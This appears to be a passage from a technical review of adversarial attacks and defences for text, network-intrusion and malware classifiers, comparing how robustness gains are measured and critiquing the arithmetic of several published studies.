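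Much of the gain from the hull method seems to come from the word vectors. When Dong and colleagues put their hardened vectors into an LSTM and trained it normally, its robust accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for an undefended LSTM. The hardened vectors probably place synonyms closer together, so replacing one with another changes the input less. A developer could therefore harden the vectors once and reuse them, although further training of the vectors might undo the effect.

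The weak point is the table of substitutes, because Dong and colleagues use the same table to define both the attacker's choices and the training region, while a real attacker can use any word that readers will accept. Zang and colleagues' sememe-based method finds about four times as many substitutes per word as the older method, and many of these could lie outside the training region. Bouri and Saoud make the same criticism of most defences that come with a proof of robustness.

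The region method needs an adjustment for program calls because inserting a call changes the length of the sequence. The developer could place empty slots in the training sequences and treat the harmless calls as substitutes for an empty slot. The allowed changes would then depend on the number and position of the slots, so robustness to insertions elsewhere would need a separate test.

### A defence from 2025 and an attack from 2026

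Bouri and Saoud harden an LSTM without running an attack during training. They calculate a matrix $M$ whose entries limit how strongly each output of the LSTM cell can respond to each of its inputs:

$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right|\le M_{ij}\quad\text{for all } x$$

The inputs are the current word's vector and the previous hidden and cell states. If an attacker changes input $j$ by $\delta_j$, output $i$ can change by at most $\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|$. The training loss is then

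$$(1-\beta)\,L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the network gives up in fit for lower sensitivity. The penalty does not depend on a list of synonyms, so it may also help against substitutes that the developer did not anticipate. But $M$ describes a single time step, and an early change passes through every later step, so small entries may still allow a large effect on the final output. Bouri and Saoud applied the method to LSTMs, S4 state-space models and convolutional networks, and report improvements in robustness of up to 8.8% over existing defences across their experiments.

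Attacks have also developed further. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, use a genetic search that chooses replacements to fit up to four words on each side. They compared it with two earlier attacks, BAE and A2T, on undefended LSTMs. The table gives the accuracy in percent, with the share of changed words in brackets:

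| Dataset | No attack | A2T | BAE | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 77.9 | 38.6 (11.4) | 25.0 (11.8) | 7.0 (20.4) |
| News articles | 91.6 | 77.5 (7.6) | 73.5 (6.7) | 62.1 (12.7) |

The genetic search does the most damage but changes nearly twice as many words, so the table does not compare the attacks at an equal number of changes. Its replacements are also less reliable, because words with different meanings, such as "good" and "bad", can fit the same context, and the search places no limit on the difference in meaning. Singh and colleagues found several cases in which it had replaced "the" with "per", and all three attacks sometimes replaced one city with another. Some apparent errors may therefore be correct answers to texts whose meaning has changed.

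Attacks on the film reviews took an average of 89 queries to the LSTM, so this search would be more practical for building training examples than one that can need thousands. Singh and colleagues did not test it on a hardened network.

### Results for transformers

Transformers are vulnerable to the same searches. Zang and colleagues' attack fooled BERT, a widely used transformer, on 98.7% of IMDB reviews, nearly as often as the bidirectional LSTM. On the sentence-pair task, it succeeded more often against BERT (78.9%) than against the LSTM (73.4%). Under Singh and colleagues' attack, BERT remained more accurate than the LSTM, scoring 19.5% on film reviews and 73.2% on news. Part of the difference is due to BERT's higher accuracy before the attack, by 6.4 points on film reviews and 3.5 on news.

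In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) dispute that such results show a weakness of the network. They asked people to judge individual word replacements from four attacks on BERT and estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks changed the meaning of the text. Training on data similar to the attacks prevented many of the errors, and an additional processing step after training brought the success rates of leading attacks below 5%.

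This estimate doesn't necessarily contradict the 92.3% agreement that Alzantot and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A review can remain clearly negative even if one of its words changes meaning slightly. Hauser and colleagues' criterion is therefore stricter than necessary for a sentiment classifier, where the label is what matters. A small change in meaning could matter more for a classifier of news topics or legal texts.

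Hauser and colleagues' percentages apply only to BERT, but the underlying problem can also affect an LSTM, because the synonym tables and word vectors that supply the replacements do not depend on the target network. It would therefore be sensible to have people read a sample of the adversarial examples before training on them. In Zang and colleagues' experiment with a bidirectional LSTM, training only on checked examples reduced the genetic search's success rate by 5.1 points instead of 3.5, with no additional examples.

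## Choosing a measure for the robustness gain

After running the attacks on both models, the developer has a list of successes, failures and distances and must reduce it to a few numbers. That choice can decide whether the hardening seems to have worked. Suppose that a developer attacks ten malicious flows on a baseline and a hardened LSTM and records the smallest change that makes each flow pass as harmless. Each row runs from the easiest flow to the hardest:

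| Model | Smallest successful change for each flow |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.4, 2.0, never, never |
| Hardened | 0.1, 0.2, 1.5, 2.0, 3.2, never, never, never, never, never |

Both models classify all ten flows correctly before the attack. The attack fails on five flows against the hardened model, compared with two against the baseline. Three other flows need large changes before the hardened model misclassifies them, but its two easiest flows need smaller changes than the baseline's two easiest.

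In symbols, the distance for input $i$ is

$$d_i=\min\big\{c(x_i,x') \,:\, x'\in A(x_i),\ f(x')\neq y_i\big\}$$

where $c$ is the cost of a change and $A(x_i)$ contains everything the attacker could do with an unlimited budget. If the model is wrong without any change, $d_i=0$. If no allowed change causes an error, $d_i=\infty$.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a real attack gives only an upper bound on the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. Any measure based on these distances can therefore make a model look more robust than it is. A lower bound requires a proof, which gives certified accuracy.

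### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

If an attacker can spend at most $\varepsilon$, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[d_i>\varepsilon]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For an attack with a fixed budget, such as projected gradient descent, the developer counts the altered inputs that the model classifies correctly. If several attacks run on the same inputs, an input should count as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each disguise four of the ten flows, robust accuracy is 60% when they disguise the same four and 20% when they have none in common. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends counting per input in this way rather than averaging separately for each attack.

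At a budget of 0.5, the baseline still classifies six of the ten flows correctly and the hardened model eight, so hardening raises robust accuracy from 60% to 80%. At a budget of 0.2, hardening lowers robust accuracy from 90% to 80%. Both figures are correct, but a developer who tests at only one of these budgets will report either a gain of 20 points or a loss of 10.

The attack success rate describes the same events from the attacker's side. It usually covers only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack:

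$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon)=\frac{\#\{i: 0<d_i\le\varepsilon\}}{\#\{i: d_i>0\}}=1-\frac{\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{RA}(0)}$$

$\mathrm{RA}(0)$ is the clean accuracy. In the example it is 100% for both models, so at a budget of 0.5 the success rate falls from 40% to 20%.

Counting only inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack isolates the effect of the attack, but it can make a worse model look better. Suppose the hardened model misclassified the two flows that are easiest to attack, even without an attack. Those flows would no longer count, and none of the other eight has a distance of 0.5 or less, so the attack success rate would fall from 20% to zero, although the model now gets two more flows wrong. Robust accuracy would stay at 80%, because it counts errors whether or not an attacker caused them.

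Studies also differ in which inputs they include when calculating an attack's success rate. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) includes only samples that the model classified correctly before the attack. Alatawi includes all altered attack records, even those that the model would have missed anyway. An undefended linear discriminant in Alatawi's study recognised only 43% of the unaltered attack records, so by this definition an attacker who changed nothing would have a success rate of 57% against it.

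Robust accuracy over all test inputs is the safer measure of a robustness gain, because the denominator is the same for both models. A developer who prefers the attack success rate can compute it on the inputs that both models classify correctly and report clean accuracy next to it.

### Mean and median distance

The budget is often hard to justify, so some researchers instead ask how far an attacker has to move a typical input. Xu and colleagues call the expected value of the smallest distance a model's "global robustness", which the developer can estimate as

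$$\bar d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i$$

Carlini and colleagues consider the mean or median distance the most useful single number for an attack without a budget. They assume that such an attack eventually succeeds on every input, because it could turn the input into a real member of another class. This assumption fails when the attacker can only delay packets or make them longer. Some flows may then have no adversarial version, and even one such flow makes the mean infinite.

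Both means are infinite in the example. Averaging over only the disguised flows gives 0.79 for the baseline and 1.40 for the hardened model, which looks like a clear gain. But if the hardened model had also resisted the attacks at 1.5, 2.0 and 3.2, only the two flows easiest to disguise would remain in its average, which would drop to 0.15, below the baseline's, even though the model would be more robust.

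The median can stay finite when a few distances are infinite. For the baseline it is 0.8, midway between the distances for the fifth and sixth flows. For the hardened model these two distances are 3.2 and infinity, so the median is infinite, although software that takes the lower of two middle values would return 3.2. The median also doesn't measure robustness on the easiest flows. The baseline's four smallest distances could all shrink to 0.01 without changing it.

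### The Adversarial Robustness Score

Hartl and colleagues designed the Adversarial Robustness Score (ARS) as a compromise between the mean and the median. With the distances in ascending order, $d_{(1)}\le d_{(2)}\le\dots\le d_{(N)}$, it is the average over the easier half:

$$\mathrm{ARS}=\frac{1}{\lceil N/2\rceil}\sum_{i=1}^{\lceil N/2\rceil}d_{(i)}$$

The brackets round up if $N$ is odd. Hartl and colleagues object that the median may describe the expected distance badly when the distances are spread very unevenly. Like the median, their measure ignores outliers and failed attacks, as long as these are in the harder half. They admit that the 50% threshold is arbitrary but find it reasonable, since an attacker who can disguise the majority of samples has succeeded.

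If fewer than half the samples can be disguised, the sum contains an infinite distance, so the score is infinite. Hartl and colleagues accept this because the attacker then has no reliable way to disguise most of the samples. They suggest reporting the share of disguised samples in that case.

In the example, the five smallest distances add up to 2.0 for the baseline and 7.0 for the hardened model. The ARS therefore rises from 0.40 to 1.40, a factor of 3.5. Almost all of the hardened model's score comes from the flows at 1.5, 2.0 and 3.2, but an attacker who can choose which flows to send would focus on the two at 0.1 and 0.2.

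The hardened model's ARS also depends on a single flow. If the attack at 3.2 had failed, only four flows would be disguised and the ARS would jump from 1.40 to infinity, while robust accuracy at every budget below 3.2 would stay the same. Hartl and colleagues also give conflicting rules for cases like this one, where exactly half the samples can be disguised. They count an attacker as successful with "at least 50%" of the samples, which agrees with their formula and gives 1.40, but elsewhere they make the score infinite if "not more than half" can be disguised.

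An infinite score can also result from too little searching. To compute the ARS, Hartl and colleagues repeat the Carlini-Wagner attack, each time giving more weight to success relative to distance. They stop once at least half the samples are disguised and none of the others could still belong to the half that is easier to disguise. If the attack has not disguised enough samples after, for example, 100 rounds, they set the score to infinity. Stopping after ten rounds could therefore produce a better score for the same model.

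Their own results give port scans through a firewall an infinite ARS, which is less reassuring than it sounds. The baseline LSTM always detected at least 66% of these scans, so up to 34% could get through. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 34% chance each time would have a 71% chance of at least one success in three tries. Whether this matters depends on how much the detected attempts would harm the attacker.

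Malicious flows that the model misses even without an attack can also distort the score. The formula allows a distance of 0, and a flow that already passes as harmless needs no alteration. On UNSW-NB15, the baseline LSTM missed about 27% of the malicious flows before any attack. If these count as zeros, they make up more than half of the easier half when all categories are pooled, and a model can raise its score by detecting more unaltered malicious flows. Adversarial training raised the share of malicious flows detected in that study, so part of the rise in the ARS may be unrelated to adversarial examples. Computing the score only on flows that both models detect before the attack would remove this effect.

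### Henderson and colleagues' adversarial gain

A robustness gain is an improvement, but the "adversarial gain" that Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, propose is a weakness. They took the word from control theory, where the gain of a system is the size of its response relative to its input. For an original input $x$ and an altered one $x'$, it is

$$\beta(x,x')=\frac{D_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)}{D_{\text{in}}(x,x')}$$

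Adversarial gain is the size of the change in a model's output divided by the size of the change in its input, so a robust model has a low gain. Either change can be measured after a transformation, for example after an encoder has turned each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning.

The measure does not require the true label, which helps with tasks such as summarising a text, where no single answer is correct. It also allows for attacks that change the meaning. In one of Henderson and colleagues' examples, the attacker added the words "cram cheesy" to a sentence that praised an actor's film work. The classifier changed its answer, but a reader might have done the same, and the measured gain was only 1.34.

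To judge whether such a value is high, they compute the same ratio for pairs of unaltered texts and call it the "real gain". It averaged 0.85 on film reviews, compared with 13.75 for adversarial examples. By this standard, the classifier's reaction to "cram cheesy" was not far from its normal behaviour. The sentiment classifier was a convolutional network, so these values are not evidence about recurrent ones.

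The ratio becomes unstable when the measured change in the input is close to zero. For another review, the sentence encoder measured no difference after the attacker added two words, so the gain was infinite. Henderson and colleagues add 0.0001 to the denominator when they compute averages. If a changed label counts as an output change of 1, one such text has a gain of 10,000 and raises the average over 1,000 texts by 10. This probably explains why the reported interval around 13.75 runs from −1.93 to 25.32, although the ratio cannot be negative. When they counted altered words instead of using the encoder, the average was 0.121, with a narrow interval from 0.115 to 0.127.

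For the ten flows, let the output distance be 1 if the answer changes and 0 otherwise. The adversarial gain of a disguised flow is then $1/d_i$, and a flow that never changes class has a gain of zero. After hardening, the largest gain rises from 5 to 10, because the easiest flow now needs a change of 0.1 instead of 0.2. The average over disguised flows also rises, from 2.2 to 3.3. Only the average over all ten flows falls, from 1.74 to 1.65. On the same data, the hardened model's ARS was three and a half times the baseline's, because the ARS is most sensitive to the larger distances in the easier half, while $1/d_i$ is most sensitive to the smallest distances.

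### The whole curve over budgets

Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting robustness against the budget instead of choosing one point. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for the ten flows:

| Budget | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Hardened | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
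| Gain in points | 0 | −10 | −10 | +10 | +20 | +40 | +40 | +30 |

The curves cross at a budget of 0.3. An operator who expects attackers to make only tiny changes should keep the baseline, and one who expects larger changes should choose the hardened model. None of the single numbers supports both decisions. The first column also gives clean accuracy, so a reader can see how much the hardening reduced it, and the last column gives the share of flows that resist very large changes.

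With real networks, too, the measured gain and the ranking depend on the size of the attack. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared an ordinary image network with four hardened ones on CIFAR-10. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 1/255, the network with standard adversarial training was the most robust of the four and misclassified 38% of images. At 8/255, it was the least robust and misclassified 92%. Its error rate was lower than the ordinary network's by 22 percentage points at 1/255, 31 at 4/255 and 8 at 8/255.

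Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers whose robustness ranking reverses from one list to the other. Yet 12 of the 22 adversarial robustness papers they collected from three major conferences gave results for only one budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also criticises this practice and reports curves instead.

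For more recent image models, the ranking of defences can depend heavily on the limit set on the perturbation. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 defences on CIFAR-10 by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with a limit on the L2 distance. When they moved the limit away from the benchmark's usual value, 17 of the defences shifted by at least five places.

A curve can also show that a model has adapted to the budget used in training. Risse and colleagues found that the curve changed slope at about that budget for two of the image datasets. Training may have pushed the decision boundary only just beyond the tested distance, in which case a test at the training budget would give the most favorable measure of the model's robustness.

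Drawing the curve takes little extra work if the attack looks for the smallest successful change. The developer runs it once per input, sorts the distances and counts how many exceed each budget. For an attack with a fixed budget, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* uses a binary search to find the smallest budget that works for each input. The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. A single-step attack can fail at a larger budget because it jumps over the region where the model is wrong. The developer should therefore test several budgets directly, find the smallest one that works for each input, and count the input as lost at that budget and all larger ones.

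The budgets should increase until the accuracy curve levels off. Carlini and colleagues recommend continuing until accuracy is zero, and treat anything else as a sign that the attack is faulty. But if the attacker can alter only certain features, the curve may level off above zero even if the attack works. The developer then needs another check, such as lifting the restrictions to see whether the attack succeeds on every flow.

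Some researchers summarise the curve by the area under it. Up to a largest budget $E$, the average height of the curve is

$$\frac{1}{E}\int_0^{E}\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\min(d_i,E)}{E}$$

Infinite distances cause no trouble here, because any distance above $E$ counts as $E$. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* computes the corresponding area for attack success, interpolating linearly between the tested budgets. But the original problem remains, because the result depends on the choice of $E$. With $E=2$, the average for the ten flows rises from 51.5% to 79%. With $E=0.3$, it falls from about 97% to 90%. With $E=0.5$, both models score exactly 86%, although their robust accuracies at 0.5 differ by 20 points.

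Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing $E$ by hand. They define a hypothetical model that matches the most robust model in their collection on each input, extend the budget until this model's robust accuracy reaches zero, and divide each real model's area by the hypothetical model's area. The resulting "Defense Optimality Index" gives a stable ranking within the collection, but adding one strong model can lower the scores of all the others. Scores from studies with different collections are therefore not comparable, and the method does not apply if some inputs are classified correctly under any change. The area is a useful supplement to the curve when $E$ is fixed before the test.

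### Differences, relative reductions and ratios

Even with a fixed measure and budget, a developer can express the gain in several ways. If the attack success rate is $a_0$ for the baseline and $a_1$ for the hardened model, then

$$\text{absolute difference}=a_0-a_1,\qquad \text{relative reduction}=\frac{a_0-a_1}{a_0},\qquad \text{ratio}=\frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

Alatawi's study shows how easily these measures are confused. Adversarial training lowered the average attack success rate from 0.56 to 0.25, which the study reports as a reduction of 44.46%. The reduction is 31 percentage points, or 55% of the baseline. Since 0.25/0.56 is about 45%, the study probably reported the share that remained as the share removed, which would understate its result.

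The abstract and conclusion give a different baseline, 0.41, but 0.56 is almost certainly right. The tables do not list attack success rates, but a reader can work them out. On average, the undefended models caught 87% of the 230,879 unaltered attack records in the test set, but only 67% when the 205,224 altered records were included. They must therefore have caught about 44% of the altered records and missed the other 56%. If the attack success rate had been 0.41, they would have caught about 74% of all the records rather than 67%.

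The choice between success and failure also affects the size of a relative change:

| | Altered records that evade detection | Altered records that the models catch |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 56% → 25% | 44% → 75% |
| Absolute difference | −31 points | +31 points |
| Relative change | −55% | +70% |
| Ratio | 0.45 | 1.70 |

The absolute difference is the best choice for the main result because it is the only measure that has the same size in both columns. A relative reduction is informative when every successful attack does about the same harm, but it can make a tiny effect look large. For example, a fall from 2% to 1% is a relative reduction of 50%.

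The two sets of models in Alatawi's study also have different output classes. The undefended models choose between "normal" and "attack", while the hardened ones have "adversarial" as a third class. An altered record counts as evading detection only if the model classifies it as normal, so a model that guessed at random would miss half of the altered records with two classes and a third of them with three. Merging "attack" and "adversarial" into one class before computing the scores would make the models comparable.

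The third class also affects the study's "Robustness Index", the average of balanced accuracy, the F1 score and the share of attacks that fail. Balanced accuracy is the mean share of correct answers per class, so it covers two classes before hardening and three afterwards. Its rise from 0.79 to 0.82 therefore has no clear meaning. A successful attack also lowers all three components, so the index counts it three times.

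Alatawi's 15 models are two feed-forward networks and 13 models of other types, such as decision trees and linear classifiers. Because none is recurrent, the study's gain should not be taken as an estimate for LSTMs or GRUs, but its arithmetic is still useful here.

*SHIELD-IDS* (2026) makes a similar mistake in the other direction. It reports accuracy under attack of 72.0% for an undefended network and 84.5% for the proposed system, and calls this an improvement of 17.4 percentage points. The improvement is 12.5 points, or 17.4% in relative terms. Errors fell from 28.0% to 15.5%, a relative reduction of 45%. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* distinguishes percentage points from relative changes. It measures how much a repair step, applied to the altered records after the attack, reduces evasion. At a budget of 0.1, the success of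 projected gradient descent fell by 15.8 percentage points, while the area under its curve shrank by 14.9% in relative terms.

### Results per class

The overall robust accuracy of 84.5% reported in *SHIELD-IDS* is weak evidence of robustness on its test data, which is a larger problem than the unit used for the gain. In the same table, an undefended support vector machine reached 86.5% accuracy under attack, two points more than the defended system. The support vector machine's precision and F1 score are exactly those of a model that gives every record the same label, on test data where that label is correct 86.5% of the time. Such a model is useless as a detector, even if its accuracy holds steady under attack.

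Overall accuracy can also understate the damage from an attack when the attacked class is rare. On UNSW-NB15, disguising every malicious flow would lower overall accuracy by at most about 3.5 points, so a defence that stopped the attack completely could gain no more than that. Robust accuracy should be computed on the malicious flows alone and reported with the false alarm rate on harmless traffic.

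Malicious flows differ greatly, and a robustness figure pooled over all of them mostly describes the most common attacks. In CIC-IDS-2017, four of the 14 attack categories in Hartl and colleagues' study account for about 97% of the malicious flows, and one of them, a flooding attack called DoS Hulk, accounts for 40%. The Heartbleed attack, which steals data from a server's memory, makes up less than 0.01% of the traffic, so a model could lose all of its robustness against it without visibly changing the average.

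A pooled ARS can omit whole categories, because it ignores the harder half of the flows. The firewalled port scans have an infinite score and make up just over a quarter of the malicious flows, so the easier half could consist entirely of other attacks. Reporting the ARS for each category, as Hartl and colleagues do, avoids this problem. Their results also show that a category's clean accuracy is a poor guide to its robustness. The LSTM easily detected unaltered flows from SlowHTTPTest, an attack that ties up a server with very slow requests, but small changes were enough to disguise them.

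Averages over attack methods also need to be broken down, because they can hide a much higher success rate for one method. Alatawi's hardened ensemble has an average attack success rate of 0.03 over eight methods. The rate is zero for seven of them and 0.27 for the eighth, a black-box attack called ZOO that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. An attacker who tried all eight would soon settle on ZOO and succeed about nine times as often as the average rate. The individually hardened models average 0.25, with rates ranging from 0.03 under the fast gradient sign method to 0.44 under ZOO. Under an L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, their rate is 0.39, compared with 0.09 for ensembles without any adversarial training.

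## Testing the hardened model with attacks it was not trained on

An attacker who can choose between methods will use whichever one works. The developer therefore has to look for any allowed change that fools the hardened model, including changes that the training attack would never have produced. The test takes six steps:

1. Fix the test inputs, the allowed changes and the budgets, and use them for both models.
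2. Choose the training attack and several others that differ from it in kind.
3. Run every attack afresh on each model, using that model's own gradients or outputs.
4. Spend the same effort on both models, counted in attack steps, restarts, queries and the number of settings tried.
5. Try the examples built on each model on the other one as well.
6. Count an input as robust only if every attempt to fool the model has failed.

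If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks and $a(x_i)$ the altered input that attack $a$ finds for the model under test, the last step gives

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

The minimum is zero if any attack succeeds. The set of attacks should include leaving the input unchanged, so that ordinary errors count too.

Many studies give only a separate robust accuracy $r_a$ for each attack, but a reader can still put limits on the worst case:

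$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{a}(1-r_a)\Big)\;\le\;\mathrm{RA}_{\text{worst}}\;\le\;\min_a r_a$$

Three attacks that leave robust accuracies of 80%, 75% and 70% could together leave anything from 25% to 70%.

Adding another attack helps only if it differs from those already in the test. Carlini and colleagues point out that one popular many-step attack is nearly identical to projected gradient descent except for the random start, so running both adds little. It is more useful to vary the attack's source of information (gradients, queries or another model), what it optimises, and whether it makes a few large changes or many small ones. Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it was the strongest one known, because training has tuned the model against it.

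Attacking the baseline with more effort than the hardened model can produce an apparent gain in robustness where none exists. Suppose that every input has an adversarial example and that each start of an attack has a 20% chance of finding it. Robust accuracy would be 80% after one start and 11% after ten independent starts. A developer who used ten starts on the baseline and one on the hardened model would report a gain of 69 points, even if the two models were equally vulnerable. The attack should also be tuned with equal effort for each model, since the best step size for one may be a poor choice for the other.

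### An LSTM that detects malware from program calls

In *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019) tested a hardened LSTM with both old and new adversarial examples. The LSTM has 128 units and reads a program's API calls, of which there are 314 types, in windows of 140 calls. If it classifies any window as malicious, the program counts as malicious, so an attacker has to get every window past it. Because of hardware limits, the researchers used only part of their collection, with 54,000 programs for training and 6,000 for testing. Half of the programs were malware.

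The attacker may add calls but not remove or change any, because that could break the program. The limit is 93 added calls per window, or two thirds of its length, which the researchers themselves call very permissive. They used four attacks:

- The random attack adds calls chosen at random.
- The ordinary white-box attack chooses calls with the help of the LSTM's gradients.
- The black-box attack takes its gradients from a substitute model, a small GRU.
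- The adaptive attack takes the defence into account. For adversarial training, this means running the white-box attack again on the retrained LSTM.

To harden the LSTM, adversarial versions replaced 14,000 of the 27,000 malicious programs in its training set, half from the black-box attack and half from the white-box attack. These examples were generated once and stayed fixed during training. On unaltered programs, accuracy stayed at 91.81% and the false alarm rate rose only from 0.89% to 0.91%.

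The researchers had some reason to expect better results than Alzantot and colleagues, who found no gain on film reviews, because there are only a few hundred types of call, far fewer than the words in a language. The hardened LSTM caught 99.09% of the adversarial sequences from the random attack, 48.32% of those from the ordinary white-box attack, 12.39% from the black-box attack and 11.16% from the adaptive attack.

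### From the share caught to a robustness gain

To turn these four percentages into gains, we also need to know what share of the attacks the baseline would have caught. The study instead gives the attack success rate against the baseline, which was 22.97% for random changes, 99.99% for the black-box attack and 100% for the other two. We can calculate the gains from these figures only if the share caught and the success rate for the same model add up to 100%.

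The success rate comes from the team's earlier attack paper. In words, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, define it as the share of detected malware that the classifier no longer detects after the attack:

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{\#\{x:\ f(x)=\text{malicious and } f(x')=\text{benign}\}}{\#\{x:\ f(x)=\text{malicious}\}}$$

Their printed formula has "or" instead of "and", which would give at least 100% for any attack, but the accompanying wording makes the meaning clear. The 2019 paper defines adversarial recall as the share caught of the "adversarial sequences generated by the attack", which could mean all attempts or only those that fooled the baseline.

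For the three gradient attacks the two readings agree, because practically every attempt fooled the baseline. For random changes, they give slightly different gains. If the 99.09% refers to all attempts, the baseline caught 77.03% and the gain is 22.06 points. If it refers only to the 22.97% that fooled the baseline, about 0.2% of attempts still succeed and the gain is about 22.8 points. The paper's abstract also treats the measures as complements, so the following table uses the first reading, with all figures in percent:

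| Attack | Success against baseline | Caught by baseline | Caught by hardened model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 22.97 | 77.03 | 99.09 | 22.06 |
| Ordinary white-box | 100 | 0 | 48.32 | 48.32 |
| Black-box | 99.99 | 0.01 | 12.39 | 12.38 |
| Adaptive white-box | 100 | 0 | 11.16 | 11.16 |

The hardened model scores highest under the random attack, but its gain there is less than half its gain under the ordinary white-box attack, because the baseline already caught most of the random attack's sequences. The random attack rarely succeeded even though it added 50% more calls to a program, compared with 0.0005% for the gradient attacks by the paper's figures.

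In the worst case over the four attacks, the hardened model catches at most 11.16% and possibly none. The gain is even smaller when counting malware that the models miss without any attack. The accuracy and false alarm rates imply that both models catch about 84.5% of unaltered malware, so under the adaptive attack the hardened model catches about 9% of all malware in the test set, and the baseline catches none.

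The researchers may have carried the baseline's black-box figure over from the 2017 paper, which reports the same 99.99% for an LSTM that was trained on far more programs and had a clean accuracy of 98.26%. Even if they did, the gain would hardly change, since the white-box attacks also fooled the baseline every time.

### How old examples inflate the gain

The two white-box rows differ by 37 points, although both use the same attack method. The adaptive attack is the white-box attack run on the retrained LSTM, so the examples in the other row must come from the baseline. More than three quarters of the apparent gain therefore disappears when the attacker computes new examples against the retrained model.

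An attack of this kind stops as soon as the model's answer changes, which leaves the example just past the decision boundary. Suppose a positive score means "malicious" and the attack has lowered the baseline's score from 2.0 to −0.05. If retraining happens to raise the score for this sequence by 0.1, the new model classifies it as malicious, but one more added call might reverse that.

Almost any change to the network can have this effect. Rosenberg and colleagues also trained an ensemble of nine LSTMs without adversarial examples, and it caught 47.91% of the old white-box examples, almost as many as the adversarially trained LSTM. The comparison is imperfect because nine networks voting together may resist old examples better than one retrained network would. A cleaner control is to retrain the baseline with new random starting weights and replay the examples on it. The share that this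 second baseline catches cannot be credited to adversarial training.

The black-box result is harder to interpret because the attack supplied 7,000 of the training examples, yet the hardened LSTM caught only 12.39% of its test examples. One possible explanation is that the test examples were generated against the hardened LSTM itself. The attack adds calls one at a time and checks the target's answer after each, stopping when the answer changes. If the target was the hardened LSTM, that would explain why the result is so close to the adaptive one, but the paper does not specify which model the attack queried. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest instead that examples built on a substitute model differ from other adversarial examples, and leave the question to future work.

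The study shows that training once on a fixed set gave this LSTM little protection. Rebuilding the examples during training might have worked better.

### The other defences in the study

Old examples also gave a misleading ranking of the defences. The table shows the share of adversarial sequences caught and the clean accuracy, both in percent:

| Defence | Old white-box examples | Black-box | Adaptive | Clean accuracy |
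|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48.32 | 12.39 | 11.16 | 91.81 |
| Adversarial signatures | 75.36 | 75.38 | 11.65 | 91.81 |
| Nearest neighbour | 88.78 | 56.12 | 11.68 | 87.85 |
| Ensemble of nine LSTMs | 47.91 | 73.00 | 19.65 | 92.59 |
| Ensemble with shifted windows | 86.27 | 56.79 | 22.72 | 92.27 |
| The same, adversarially trained | 86.27 | 56.79 | 27.19 | 92.21 |
| Sequence squeezing | 86.96 | 48.57 | 38.76 | 90.81 |

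The signature method looks for runs of five calls that occurred only in adversarial training examples. The nearest-neighbour method classifies the most similar training sequence instead of the input. This method performs best on old examples but loses 77 points under the adaptive attack, which keeps altering the program until its nearest neighbour is harmless. In the ensemble with shifted windows, each LSTM starts reading ten calls later than the one before.

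Under the adaptive attack, training the ensemble members on adversarial examples raised the share caught by 1.5 points for the plain ensemble and by 4.5 points for the one with shifted windows. Both gains are smaller than the 11 points for the single LSTM. On the other two gradient attacks, this training made almost no difference to the ensembles.

Sequence squeezing, the researchers' own method, detects adversarial programs without retraining the classifier. It merges calls with similar functions, such as two variants of the same request, reducing the 314 call types to 157. The LSTM then classifies both the original and the simplified sequence. If its confidence differs between the two by more than 0.18, the detector treats the program as adversarial.

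This method did best under adaptive attack, catching 38.76%, but the attacks were not equally thorough. The attacker stopped after ten rounds against sequence squeezing and the nearest-neighbour method, and might have succeeded more often with more rounds. The attacker targeted the ensembles one LSTM at a time and combined the added calls. Attacking the averaged score, which decides the classification, might have done more damage. The measured advantage over adversarial training is large enough that it is probably real, but its true size is uncertain.

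*Sequence Squeezing* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the work, states that the method reduced the effectiveness of attacks from 99.9% to 15%. In the 2019 results, the rate was close to 15% only for old white-box examples, 13% of which got through, while 61% got through under the adaptive attack.

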